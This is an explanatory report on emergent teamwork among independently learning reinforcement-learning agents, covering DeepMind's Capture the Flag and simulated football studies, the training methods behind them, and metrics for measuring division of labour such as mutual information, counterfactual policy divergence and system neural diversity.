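# Emergent team strategies in independent reinforcement learning: Capture the Flag and division of labour in simulated physical environments

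## What does it mean for independently learning agents to work as a team?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Team games are a common test for it. In some experiments, each player learns only from its own experience, with no programmed tactics and no central controller. After enough matches, these players have still learned to guard a base, follow a teammate or pass a ball.

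Much of the evidence comes from two lines of work at DeepMind, one on a video game and one on football in simulated physics. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag on a randomly generated map, and the side with more captures after five minutes wins. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) adapted that training scheme to two-against-two football between players with very simple bodies, and *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) later used humanoid players. This shared origin makes the two lines easier to compare, but the comparison is far from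 a controlled experiment. For example, the Capture the Flag agents receive screen pixels, while the footballers receive positions and velocities as numbers.

### Learning by trial and error

Suppose two teammates, A and B, have a ball and a goal to attack. At each step, A receives an *observation*, such as where the ball and B are, and chooses an *action*, such as running left or kicking. A's *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A also receives a *reward*, a number that is +1 when its side scores, −1 when it concedes, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A learning algorithm moves towards that policy by letting the agent act, recording the rewards that follow, and adjusting the network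 so that actions that turned out well become more likely.

Most systems give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the sum is the *discounted return*. The choice of γ matters a good deal for teamwork. In the 2019 football environment, a player picks a new action every 0.05 seconds, so a goal ten seconds away is 200 decisions away. That goal counts for about 0.13 of its undiscounted value with γ = 0.99 and about 0.82 with γ = 0.999. A player with the smaller factor has little reason to learn a pass that leads to a goal only after a long build-up.

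### Several learners in one world

The standard mathematical model for this situation is the *Markov game*. It has *n* agents and a state *s*, which is the full situation on the pitch. Agent *i* sees only its own observation of the state, picks its own action and receives its own reward. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the actions of all *n* agents. "Markov" means that, given the present state and actions, earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. However, each agent sees only part of the state, so memory of what it saw earlier can still help it.

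The agents' rewards determine what kind of game they are playing. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is fully cooperative. In football, teammates have largely the same interests, which conflict with those of their opponents.

An *independent learner* adjusts its own policy, using its own observations and rewards, and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Liu and colleagues write the quantity that player *i* tries to maximise as

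$$J^i(\pi^i; \pi^{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

Here π^i is the player's own policy, π^{\i} is the policies of all the other players, r^i_t is the player's reward at step *t*, and *H* is the length of the match. The expectation averages over chance in the game and in the players' choices. The learner can change only π^i, but the value also depends on π^{\i}. This is still true when players share a reward. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) study pairs of simulated cooks who receive identical rewards, and each cook still optimises its own return separately.

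Learning is difficult for each agent because the others are learning too, which can change its best action. Suppose A and B are teammates who can each either chase the ball or wait in front of goal. If one chases and the other waits, they score 60% of the time; if both chase, they get in each other's way and score 20% of the time; if both wait, they never score. While B chases nine times in ten, the team scores 54% of the time if A waits and 24% if A chases, so A should learn to wait. But B is also learning, and may come to chase only two times in ten. The team then scores 12% of the time if A waits and 52% if A chases, so A should now chase, even though the ball, the pitch and the rules are the same.

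Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that as one agent updates its policy, the other's best response changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return may rise or fall even while its own policy stays fixed. If the other players keep their policies fixed, ordinary single-agent algorithms suffice, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017).

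How much this hurts in practice is less clear than the theory might suggest. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an independent learner using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, in effect averages over whatever its teammates did during training. If B has since changed its behaviour, those averages are out of date. The method may then never converge, and nobody has established general conditions under which it would. Yet Amato also reports that it can perform well. Independent learners that adjust their policies directly do converge, under mild assumptions, to a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves, though a better one may exist).

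### Degrees of independence

How independent agents are depends mainly on what they share while they learn. At one extreme, a single controller sees everything and picks an action for every player. This removes the problem of teammates changing their behaviour as they learn, but it scales badly, because two players with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while ten such players have nearly ten million. At the other extreme, every agent has its own policy and learns only from its own data. *Centralised training* lies between these extremes. The learning algorithm uses information from all agents, but each agent later acts on its own observations. For instance, the algorithm might use what agent B saw and did to judge agent A's move.

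*Parameter sharing* is a popular compromise in which several agents run copies of one network, trained on the experience of all of them. A and B then differ only in what they observe, unless the designers add an input that identifies each player. Amato does not count this as strictly decentralised, because the agents must share a network during training. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) notes that sharing makes learning more efficient but can make teammates behave very much alike, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to see different roles. Its experiments include an identity input as a remedy.

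The evidence is mixed on whether centralised training produces better teams than independent learning. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated predators hunting in pairs on a small grid. Pairs that learned one table of values for their joint actions coordinated no more than pairs of independent learners. One predator could catch prey alone, so the result may not carry over to tasks that need two, but it is still a reason not to assume that independent learning makes coordination worse.

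### Opponents, populations and scores

A team also needs opponents. In *self-play*, an agent trains against present or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Past copies matter because an agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat older styles. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI's team for the five-a-side video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones to avoid this problem. Self-play is nearly the same as parameter sharing when A and its opponent run one network that learns from both sides of the match.

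*Population-based training* trains many agents in parallel. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune a learning algorithm's settings, such as the size of each update. Every member of the population trains as usual for a while. A member that performs poorly then copies the network and settings of a better one, changes the settings at random and continues training. In team games, the population also supplies varied teammates and opponents. Both the Capture-the-Flag scheme and the simulated football rely on population-based training.

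Population-based training complicates the label "independent". The agents learn from their own observations and rewards, but a procedure outside the game compares their results and copies networks from one to another. Amato takes a broad view of centralised training, counting any coordination during learning that the agents lack when they act. On this view, population-based training has a centralised element, though it gives A no information during a match about what B sees or intends.

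Goals and wins are rare, and a beginner moving at random may never score. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, which are extra, more frequent rewards that guide learning towards scoring and winning. In the 2019 football study, one of the shaping rewards was for a player's speed towards the ball. This gets a beginner moving, but if the reward stays large, A and B will both keep running at the ball. Liu and colleagues used population-based training to adjust the reward's weight according to match results, so that it could shrink once players no longer needed it.

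Many studies compare players using the *Elo rating*, borrowed from chess. Ratings go up after wins and down after losses, with larger changes for surprising results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. On the usual chess scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo places all players on a single scale, so it can't represent circular results like those in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues found three football teams with this pattern. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ranked B first of ten and A only fifth, which implied that B would beat A 62% of the time, but B won about 40% of those games. A high rating therefore shows success against a particular field of opponents, but not whether it came from good teamwork or good individual play.

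### Buttons, forces and bodies

The two lines of work differ most visibly in how a player moves. Under *discrete control*, an agent chooses from a finite list of actions at each step. The Capture-the-Flag agents do this through a simulated gamepad, and "go forward" always works because the game engine handles the walking. Under *continuous control*, an agent sets real-valued quantities such as forces, torques or joint positions. The footballers of 2019 set three: a push forwards or backwards, a twist around the vertical axis, and a downward force for jumping. The humanoids of 2021 set 56 desired joint positions every 30 milliseconds, and they fall over if they set them badly.

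*Embodiment* means having a body, with mass, joints and limits that the agent must manage. It often accompanies continuous control but doesn't require it. The predators that Atif and colleagues studied move between grid squares using five discrete actions, yet they have bodies in a minimal sense, because the experiments limit their speed and, in some settings, their endurance. Differences in results between video games and physical simulations could come from the type of action, from the body, or from neither.

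### From coordination to roles

Here, a behaviour is *emergent* if nobody programmed it or directly rewarded it. In the 2019 football study, the rewards covered only goals, speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal, so passing to a teammate was emergent but running towards the ball was not. The humanoid study is harder to classify because its players first imitated recordings of human footballers and then practised drills, including kicking the ball to a distant fixed target. A later pass to a teammate therefore draws on a skill that the researchers trained on purpose, though the choice of when to pass and to whom could still emerge.

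*Coordination* is the broadest term for what teammates do together. It means that each acts in a way that fits what the others are doing. Winning more does not establish coordination, since two players who ignore each other will also win more as each improves. As one part of their test, Atif and colleagues instead check whether a pair "beats its parts", meaning that two predators catch more together than expected from the gains each makes with a random partner.

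*Division of labour* is narrower than coordination. It means that teammates do different, complementary jobs at the same time. Mieczkowski and colleagues give an example from the cooking game Overcooked. In a specialist team, one cook puts the vegetables in the pot while the other fetches a bowl and serves the soup. In a generalist team, each cook makes whole soups alone. The generalists may still coordinate, by keeping out of each other's way, without dividing any labour. With enough pots and room, they can be faster than specialists because neither has to wait for the other.

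A division of labour may last a few seconds or persist across matches. A *situational role* is a job that an agent takes because of its current situation and gives up when that changes. If A is nearer the ball, A chases and B drops back; when the ball rolls towards B, they swap. A *fixed role* is a job that the same agent keeps across situations and matches. For example, A defends wherever the ball is and whoever its partner is. You cannot distinguish the two from a single clip of play, because either may show one player attacking and one defending. To test which it is, you can swap the players' starting positions. The roles are situational if the jobs stay with the positions and fixed if they move with the players.

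The way agents are trained can limit how teammates divide labour. In the 2021 humanoid football study, the two members of a team are clones running the same policy, and Liu and colleagues neither assigned them roles nor gave them player numbers to observe. Any difference in what they do must come from what each has seen, felt and done in the match so far. Because the players have memory, an early difference could in principle last for the rest of the match, but neither clone can have a built-in tendency to defend that the other lacks. Players with separate networks can become lasting specialists, but won't necessarily. In the 2019 study, the researchers drew all four players of each training match at random from a population of 32, so a player able only to defend would sometimes have been paired with another such player, leaving nobody to score.

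## How can division of labour between agents be measured?

Researchers have measured division of labour by counting events over many matches, moving players around to see how their teammates react, and comparing learned policies directly. No single number measures both situational and fixed roles.

### Counting what happens in matches

In both of their football studies, Liu and colleagues recorded the share of timesteps in which teammates are at least 5 m apart. This share drops when both players chase the ball, so it detects crowding. But a pair can score high without any teamwork. The 2019 matches began with players at random positions on a 24 m by 18 m test pitch, where two random points are at least 5 m apart about 85% of the time. Pairs that never moved would therefore average about 0.85.

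Passes are closer to what people mean by teamwork. The studies count a pass whenever two teammates touch the ball one after the other. Teammates jostling around the ball produce many short passes by accident, so passes of 10 m or more are better evidence. But players who learn to kick harder will also produce more long passes. To check for this, the 2019 study counted interceptions over 10 m, where an opponent makes the next touch. Harder kicking should increase both, but only the long passes became more common. The humanoid study instead reported passes of at least 5 m as a share of all touches. That share drops if a player starts dribbling with many small touches, even if it passes just as often per minute.

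The humanoid study also has a statistic called "division of labour", which Liu and colleagues define in two slightly different ways. The main text gives a *whole-match* version: the share of all timesteps in which exactly one teammate is within 2 m of the ball. The appendix gives a *near-ball* version, which ignores timesteps when nobody on the team is close:

$$\text{DOL} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of timesteps with both teammates within 2 m}}{\text{share of timesteps with at least one within 2 m}}$$

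Here are ten invented snapshots of players A and B.

| Snapshot | A's distance to ball | B's distance to ball | Players within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 9.0 m | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | 7.0 m | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 m | 1.6 m | 2 |
| 4 | 1.8 m | 6.0 m | 1 |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 5.0 m | 0 |
| 6 | 6.0 m | 0.8 m | 1 |
| 7 | 8.0 m | 1.5 m | 1 |
| 8 | 1.4 m | 0.9 m | 2 |
| 9 | 3.0 m | 7.0 m | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7 m | 11.0 m | 1 |

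Exactly one player is close in six snapshots, so the whole-match score is 0.6. At least one is close in eight and both are close in two, so the near-ball score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The whole-match score equals the near-ball score multiplied by the share of time the team has anyone near the ball (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), so unlike the near-ball score, it also rewards getting to the ball. A team that had one player near the ball in one timestep out of 100, and never had two, would get 0.01 on the whole-match version and 1 on the near-ball version.

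Both versions have a serious flaw, because a team with one idle player can score at least as high as a team that divides the work. Suppose B falls over far from the ball at the start and never gets up, while A moves exactly as before. A is within 2 m of the ball in snapshots 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 10, so the whole-match score is still 0.6. The near-ball score rises to 1 because B is never near the ball when A is.

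The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, could show how evenly players share the work. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of bee colonies, uses it to describe how unevenly workers share foraging trips. For ball touches in a team of two, it would be 0 if both players had the same number and 0.5 if one had them all. But touch counts would barely distinguish an idle player from a striker who waits upfield for passes, since both rarely touch the ball. A more direct test would be to replace the player who rarely touches the ball with a motionless dummy. If the team still wins as often, that player wasn't contributing much.

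Another problem with the humanoid statistic is that some of the spacing it measures may result from the training reward rather than from anything the players discovered about teamwork. A player was rewarded for moving towards the ball only while it was the closest on its team, so its teammate gained nothing from that reward by chasing the ball too. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because crowding increased early in training under the same reward and declined only later.

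Liu and colleagues averaged these statistics over 300 episodes played by the best three players in a population, and their standard errors describe variation between those episodes. The standard errors don't measure how much the statistics would change if someone trained a new population from scratch.

*Off-ball scoring opportunity* (OBSO) comes from the analysis of human football and rates the position of a player who doesn't have the ball. For each small patch of the pitch, it multiplies the probabilities that the ball goes there next, that the player would control it there, and that a shot from there would score. To estimate control, the model assumes that the player keeps moving in the same direction for half a second and then runs straight to where the ball will arrive. Liu and colleagues report the value at the spot where a teammate received the ball, averaged over passes of 15 m or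 more.

A player who stood idle in a corner would get a low OBSO, so it is a more demanding measure than the distance between teammates. However, its estimate of the chance of scoring depends only on distance from goal and ignores any defender in the way. The average also covers only completed passes, so it leaves out good runs that the passer ignored. Liu and colleagues refitted the model at each stage of training, using the players' current speed and scoring record. OBSO can therefore rise when players get better at shooting from a distance, even if their positioning has not improved.

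### Testing whether players react to each other

Match statistics describe where players end up, but not why. *Counterfactual policy divergence* is an attempt to get at the reason. Researchers take a scene, move one object, such as the ball or a teammate, and calculate how much the player's action probabilities change. In the notation of the humanoid study, slightly simplified,

$$\text{CPD}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{s_b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{b'} \mid s_b}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s_{b'})) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s_b))\big)\big]\Big]$$

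Here *b* is the object, s_b is the original scene, s_{b'} is the same scene with *b* at a random new position, φ turns a scene into what the player observes, and π gives its action probabilities. The two expectations average over scenes and over new positions. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

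Suppose A kicks right 80% of the time and left 20% when B is on the right, and the reverse when B is on the left. Moving B from right to left gives a divergence of 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits. If A ignores B, the probabilities stay the same and the divergence is 0.

A positive value shows that B's position influences A, but not that A is cooperating. A might be passing to B, avoiding a collision or racing B to the ball. The method is also harder to apply to players with memory, because their memory would still reflect the scene before the change. The 2019 study therefore applied it only to players without memory, trying ten replacement values at each step. The humanoid study applied it to players with memory, but only at the first timestep of a game, so its results describe how players react at the start and not in the middle of a move.

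The size of the CPD can also be misleading. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, point out that KL divergence grows without limit as policies become nearly deterministic. For two bell curves of equal width, it is proportional to the squared gap between their centres divided by the squared width. If a player becomes more precise, so that the curves are ten times narrower, and the gap stays the same, the divergence is a hundred times larger. Players usually become more precise as they train, so a rising CPD for the teammate doesn't by itself mean that the player pays more attention to the teammate. It is safer to compare the teammate's influence with the ball's at the same stage of training, since greater precision inflates both.

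A *probe task* tests for one behaviour in a staged situation. In the humanoid version, a passer starts deep in its own half with the ball nearby, a teammate starts near the halfway line on the left or right wing, and two defenders start in the middle. The game lasts five seconds. The passer scores 1 if its first forward kick goes towards the teammate's side and 0 if it goes towards the other side. It scores 0.5 if it kicks backwards or if a defender touches the ball first. The teammate is equally likely to be on either wing, so a passer that always kicks left will average 0.5. Only a score above that suggests the passer takes the teammate into account.

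This score depends only on the kick's direction, so a kick slightly off centre counts as much as a perfect pass. The 2019 version counted completed passes and interceptions during the first five seconds, which is a stricter test of execution but mixes the decision to pass with the skill to do it. The difference between the two matters a lot for humanoids, which may fall over while kicking. In both versions, the researchers chose a situation in which passing is a good idea, so a good score doesn't show that players often get into such situations or pass in others.

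Liu and colleagues added a second measurement to the humanoid probe. Each player's learning system estimates future reward from scoring, and the researchers checked whether this estimate is higher when the ball is heading for the teammate's wing than for the empty one. A positive correlation suggests that the player has learned that a teammate with the ball is valuable. This correlation can appear even in a player that kicks too badly to complete the pass.

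### Finding behaviours without naming them first

All of these measures require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues also used *unsupervised clustering*, which groups similar pieces of play without human labels. They cut matches into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the player was in its home base, could see its teammate or was carrying a flag. Each clip was a grid of 1,680 zeros and ones.

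They then trained an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses each clip into a short code of 128 numbers and the other tries to rebuild the clip from that code. Similar clips tend to receive similar codes. A statistical model sorted 400,000 of these codes into 32 clusters. People then looked at the clusters and gave them names such as "home base defence" or "teammate following". A player's behavioural fingerprint is how often each cluster occurs in its play. The researchers compared fingerprints using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two fingerprints are identical and 1 when they have no behaviour in common.

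This method can find tactics that nobody thought to count, but it still depends on human choices. The researchers picked the 56 features and the number of clusters, and a different number of clusters could split one tactic into two or merge two into one. Two seconds is also too short to cover a whole attack.

The main limitation of fingerprints for measuring division of labour is that they add up behaviour over time. Suppose teammates A and B each spend half their time defending and half attacking. Their fingerprints are the same whether they take opposite roles and swap halfway, or both defend and then both attack. To tell these cases apart, you need to compare the two teammates' clusters at the same moment.

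### Does knowing the player tell you the job?

Behavioural ecologists have faced a similar problem with insects, and they usually define division of labour more narrowly than this report does. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* defines it as consistency within each individual together with differences between individuals, which amounts to fixed roles. The paper adds that one metric can hardly capture both properties, and uses four.

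A common index comes from Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004), in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*. It rests on *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the player and Y is the job,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x,y) is the share of all recorded work in which player *x* does job *y*, while p(x) and p(y) are the total shares for that player and that job. With two equally common jobs, the result ranges from 0 bits, when knowing the player doesn't help you predict the job, to 1 bit, when each player does only one job.

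If A and B always do different jobs, one attacking and one defending, but a fair coin decides at every moment who does which, then labour is fully divided at every moment. Yet each of the four combinations of player and job makes up a quarter of the record, so every term contains log₂(0.25/(0.5 × 0.5)) = log₂ 1 = 0, and knowing the player gives 0 bits of information about the job. The table compares this team with two others whose members also never do the same job at once.

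| How A and B split the jobs | Moments with different jobs | Information about job from player |
|---|---|---|
| A coin decides who attacks | 100% | 0 bits |
| A attacks 75% of the time, B 25% | 100% | 0.19 bits |
| A always attacks, B always defends | 100% | 1 bit |

The middle row also shows that the scale isn't intuitive: a clear preference for one job yields less than a fifth of the maximum.

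To compare teams with different numbers of players and jobs, researchers divide the mutual information by an entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly something is spread. Dividing by the entropy of the jobs gives the share of uncertainty about the job that disappears once you know the player. Dividing by the entropy of the players shows how well the job predicts the player. The two results can differ. If A only defends while B and C only attack, knowing the player tells you the job, but an attacker could be either B or C. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, reports the index in both directions, along with an overall value. As its title indicates, strong specialisation does not guarantee good performance.

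Whether the index counts an idle player depends on how researchers label behaviour. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, a study of cichlid fish that compares size classes instead of individuals, explains that the entropy across classes is 0 when one class does all the work. Likewise, if A does everything and researchers record only work, A is the only player in the data, so identity gives no information about the task. But if they label B's standing around as "waiting upfield", B counts as a perfect specialist.

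Small samples exaggerate specialisation. If you see A attack once and B defend once, the calculation gives the full 1 bit, although both may have chosen at random. The result also depends on the length of the record. If A and B keep their jobs throughout a match but swap before the next, the index is 1 for each match and 0 for the two together. The bee study computed its values for separate days and for all days combined, which is a simple way to find such patterns.

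Even a lasting link between player and job may come from the situation, such as where each player starts. Gorelick and Bertram (2010), in *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices*, extended the approach to tables with three or more variables, so researchers could include a variable such as the ball's position. Suppose A attacks when the ball is on the left and B attacks when it is on the right, and the ball spends equal time on each side. Knowing only the player or only the side of the pitch gives 0 bits about the job, but knowing both gives 1 bit. A two-way table of player and job would therefore make these situational roles look random, even though the ball's position fully determines each player's job.

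A simpler measure, *D*, looks at whether individuals stick to a task:

$$D = \frac{\bar{q}}{p_1^2 + p_2^2} - 1$$

Here q̄ is the average probability that an individual repeats its previous task, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two tasks in the group. The denominator is the chance of a repeat if everyone picked tasks at random in those proportions. According to *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, *D* is 1 for full specialists, 0 for random choice (as in the coin-flipping team) and −1 for individuals who switch every time.

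However, full specialists reach *D* = 1 only if both tasks are equally common. With a 90:10 split, agents choosing tasks at random repeat their previous task 82% of the time, so perfect specialists score 1/0.82 − 1 = 0.22. *D* can also be high when agents switch tasks slowly rather than specialise. If agents A and B swap tasks every hundred steps, each repeats its previous task 99% of the time and *D* is 0.98, although over a long match each spends half its time on each task.

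### Comparing the policies themselves

Another approach measures how differently two agents would act in the same situation, without using job labels. In 2000, Balch proposed such a measure for robot teams, called *hierarchic social entropy*. It sorts robots into groups whose behaviour differs by no more than some threshold and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. Four robots in four separate groups give 2 bits, two groups of two give 1 bit, and a single group gives 0. Because the result depends on the threshold, the measure adds up the entropy over all thresholds, which gives large differences in behaviour more weight than small ones.

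*System neural diversity* (SND) is a more recent alternative from Bettini and colleagues. They collect observations by running the team, feed each observation to both agents' policies, and measure the distance between the resulting action distributions. SND is the average distance over all pairs of agents:

$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

The distance d(i,j) is the Wasserstein distance between two policies' action distributions, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. As the policies become less random, it approaches the ordinary distance between their average actions, whereas KL divergence can grow without bound.

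Team size affects the two measures differently. Bettini and colleagues trained simulated agents to travel to assigned goals. When every agent had its own goal, going from two agents to eight left SND almost unchanged (1.51 to 1.43), while social entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21. When half the agents shared one goal and half another, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81 as the team grew, because more pairs behaved alike, while social entropy rose slightly to 1.91. For a team of two, as in most of the football and Capture-the-Flag experiments, the choice of measure makes little difference because both reduce to the distance between the two policies.

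A large distance between policies doesn't necessarily mean a useful division of labour. Two players can have different policies but do the same job, such as when one dribbles with small touches and the other with big ones. Averaging can also hide useful differences. In another experiment, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rod, had to get through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. They succeeded only with separate policies, yet their SND declined during training. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots needed to act differently only while lining up with the gaps and could behave alike for the rest of the trip.

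Policy distance also misses every role that comes from the situation. Two agents running the same policy have an SND of 0 by definition, however well they split the work, and this applies to the clones in the humanoid football teams. Bettini and colleagues tested two identical robots joined by a rod that carried an off-centre weight. A pair sharing one policy learned to get through a gap as well as a pair with separate policies, because each robot could work out from its own motion which end it was on. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the robots' observations, the pair with separate policies did better because its members didn't have to infer their roles from those observations.

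## How did the Capture-the-Flag agents learn to play in teams?

DeepMind's "For The Win" (FTW) agents learned to play Capture the Flag through two nested loops. In the inner loop, each agent learned by trial and error from frequent rewards for events such as picking up a flag. In the outer loop, population-based training adjusted the size of those rewards, along with other settings, to make winning more likely. Jaderberg and colleagues described the method in a 2018 preprint and published a later version of the paper in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

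### The game and its maps

To score, a player touches the flag in the opponents' base, carries it home and runs into its own team's flag, which must be at its base for the capture to count. Players can also "tag" opponents with a gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and reappears in its own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base at once if a member of its own team touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up and can continue carrying it home.

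Attack and defence depend on each other. Suppose A and B are teammates, and B brings home the opponents' flag while an opponent has theirs. B can't score until A or B recovers their own flag. A team has to attack to score, but it can get stuck this way if it never defends. One player can do both jobs in turn, so a division of labour helps but isn't required.

Each match takes place on a randomly chosen map. The indoor maps are flat mazes of rooms and corridors, built on a grid of 13 × 13 or 17 × 17 cells. A program generates half of each maze and adds a rotated copy as the other half, so neither side has an advantage. The outdoor maps are hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. The researchers generated 1,000 of these and set aside ten for testing. Because the layout varies between matches, an agent can't rely on guarding a particular spot and has to learn what a base looks like and how to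 find its way back there. This is easier on the indoor maps, where the red team's base is always red and the blue team's is always blue.

### What an agent sees and does

An agent receives 15 images per second, each 84 × 84 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The images show the game from the agent's own position, so they don't include a teammate in another room. Teammates also have no way to send each other messages. However, the screen displays the status of the flags, so an agent can find out that an opponent has taken its team's flag even when it is far from its base.

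After each image, the agent chooses one option from each of six groups.

| Part of the action | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | left or right, each at a small or large angle, or neither | 5 |
| Look | up, down or neither | 3 |
| Step sideways | left, right or neither | 3 |
| Walk | forwards, backwards or neither | 3 |
| Tag | yes or no | 2 |
| Jump | yes or no | 2 |

At each step, an agent chooses one of 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 combinations of controls. The game would accept any angle for turning and looking, but the researchers limited agents to a fixed set of angles to simplify the task. The game repeats each choice for four frames, and a five-minute match contains 4,500 choices.

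### Rewards for thirteen events

A win or loss at the end of the match gives an agent very little to learn from. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a future reward loses half its weight about every 4.6 seconds. The final result counts for about 0.0001 of its full value for a choice made one minute before the end.

Quake III Arena awards points for some events during a match. Jaderberg and colleagues used a list of 13 events, and each FTW agent had its own reward for each one. At the start of training, these rewards had the signs shown below and random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The last column gives the game's standard points, which the researchers used as fixed rewards for simpler agents.

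| Event | Starting sign for FTW agents | Standard points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
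| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Suppose B is at home with the opponents' flag while an opponent runs off with the flag of A and B. A tags this opponent, touches the dropped flag one second (15 steps) later, and B captures three seconds after that. With the standard points, A's discounted return, counted from the tag, is

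$$2 + 1 \times 0.99^{15} + 5 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 2 + 0.86 + 2.74 = 5.60$$

B's return is 6 × 0.99^60 ≈ 3.28. A earns more than B from this episode even though B made the capture, partly because A receives 5 points for its teammate's success.

Nobody rewarded the agents for guarding a base or following a teammate, so these behaviours are emergent in the sense used here. But three of the 13 events concern a teammate, and all three started with a positive reward. The agents were therefore rewarded for a teammate's capture from the start and had to learn only how to help make one happen.

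### The inner loop and the outer loop

For agent *p*, the inner loop tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of its own rewards:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here π_p is the agent's policy, ρ_{p,t} is the game-point signal the agent receives at step *t*, and **w**_p is the table that converts this signal into a reward. The expectation is over teammates, opponents, maps and the chance events in a match.

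The outer loop has a different target:

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}\left(\pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi}\text{'s team wins}\right)\right]$$

φ_p stands for the agent's other settings, such as the size of each learning update, and π for the whole population. The policy now has the superscript **w**,φ because it is the result of training with those rewards and settings. The outer loop doesn't adjust the network step by step. It looks for rewards and settings under which the inner loop produces a winner.

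Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account of the *Science* version, that the agents learn everything from "a single reinforcement signal per match", whether their team won. This describes the outer loop better than the inner one, because the inner loop also used the game's points, and the researchers chose which events started out as good or bad.

1,920 programs played matches in parallel. Every 100 steps, or about seven seconds of play, each program sent a record of each player's observations, actions and rewards to the learning process for that player's policy. Once the process had 32 records, it updated the policy's network. The network also estimated future reward, and the update made actions more likely if they led to more reward than estimated. Because the matches may have used a slightly older copy of the policy, the algorithm corrected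 for the delay.

The networks also trained on two side tasks meant to help them extract useful information from the images. They predicted rewards from sequences of three images, and they learned which actions change the pixels on the screen.

### Choosing teammates and opponents

The researchers trained 30 agents at once. For each match, the system picked one of them at random and then chose three others, preferring those with similar skill. If the first agent's estimated chance of beating another agent was *P*, that agent's relative weight in the draw was

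$$\exp\left(-\frac{(P - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{6}$$

When choosing opponents, the system gave an equal opponent a weight of 1. The weight fell to 0.61 if the first agent was expected to win two thirds of the time, 0.14 at five sixths, and 0.01 if it was expected to win every time. This favoured close matches, because a player who always wins or always loses learns little from the result. The system then split the four agents into two teams at random.

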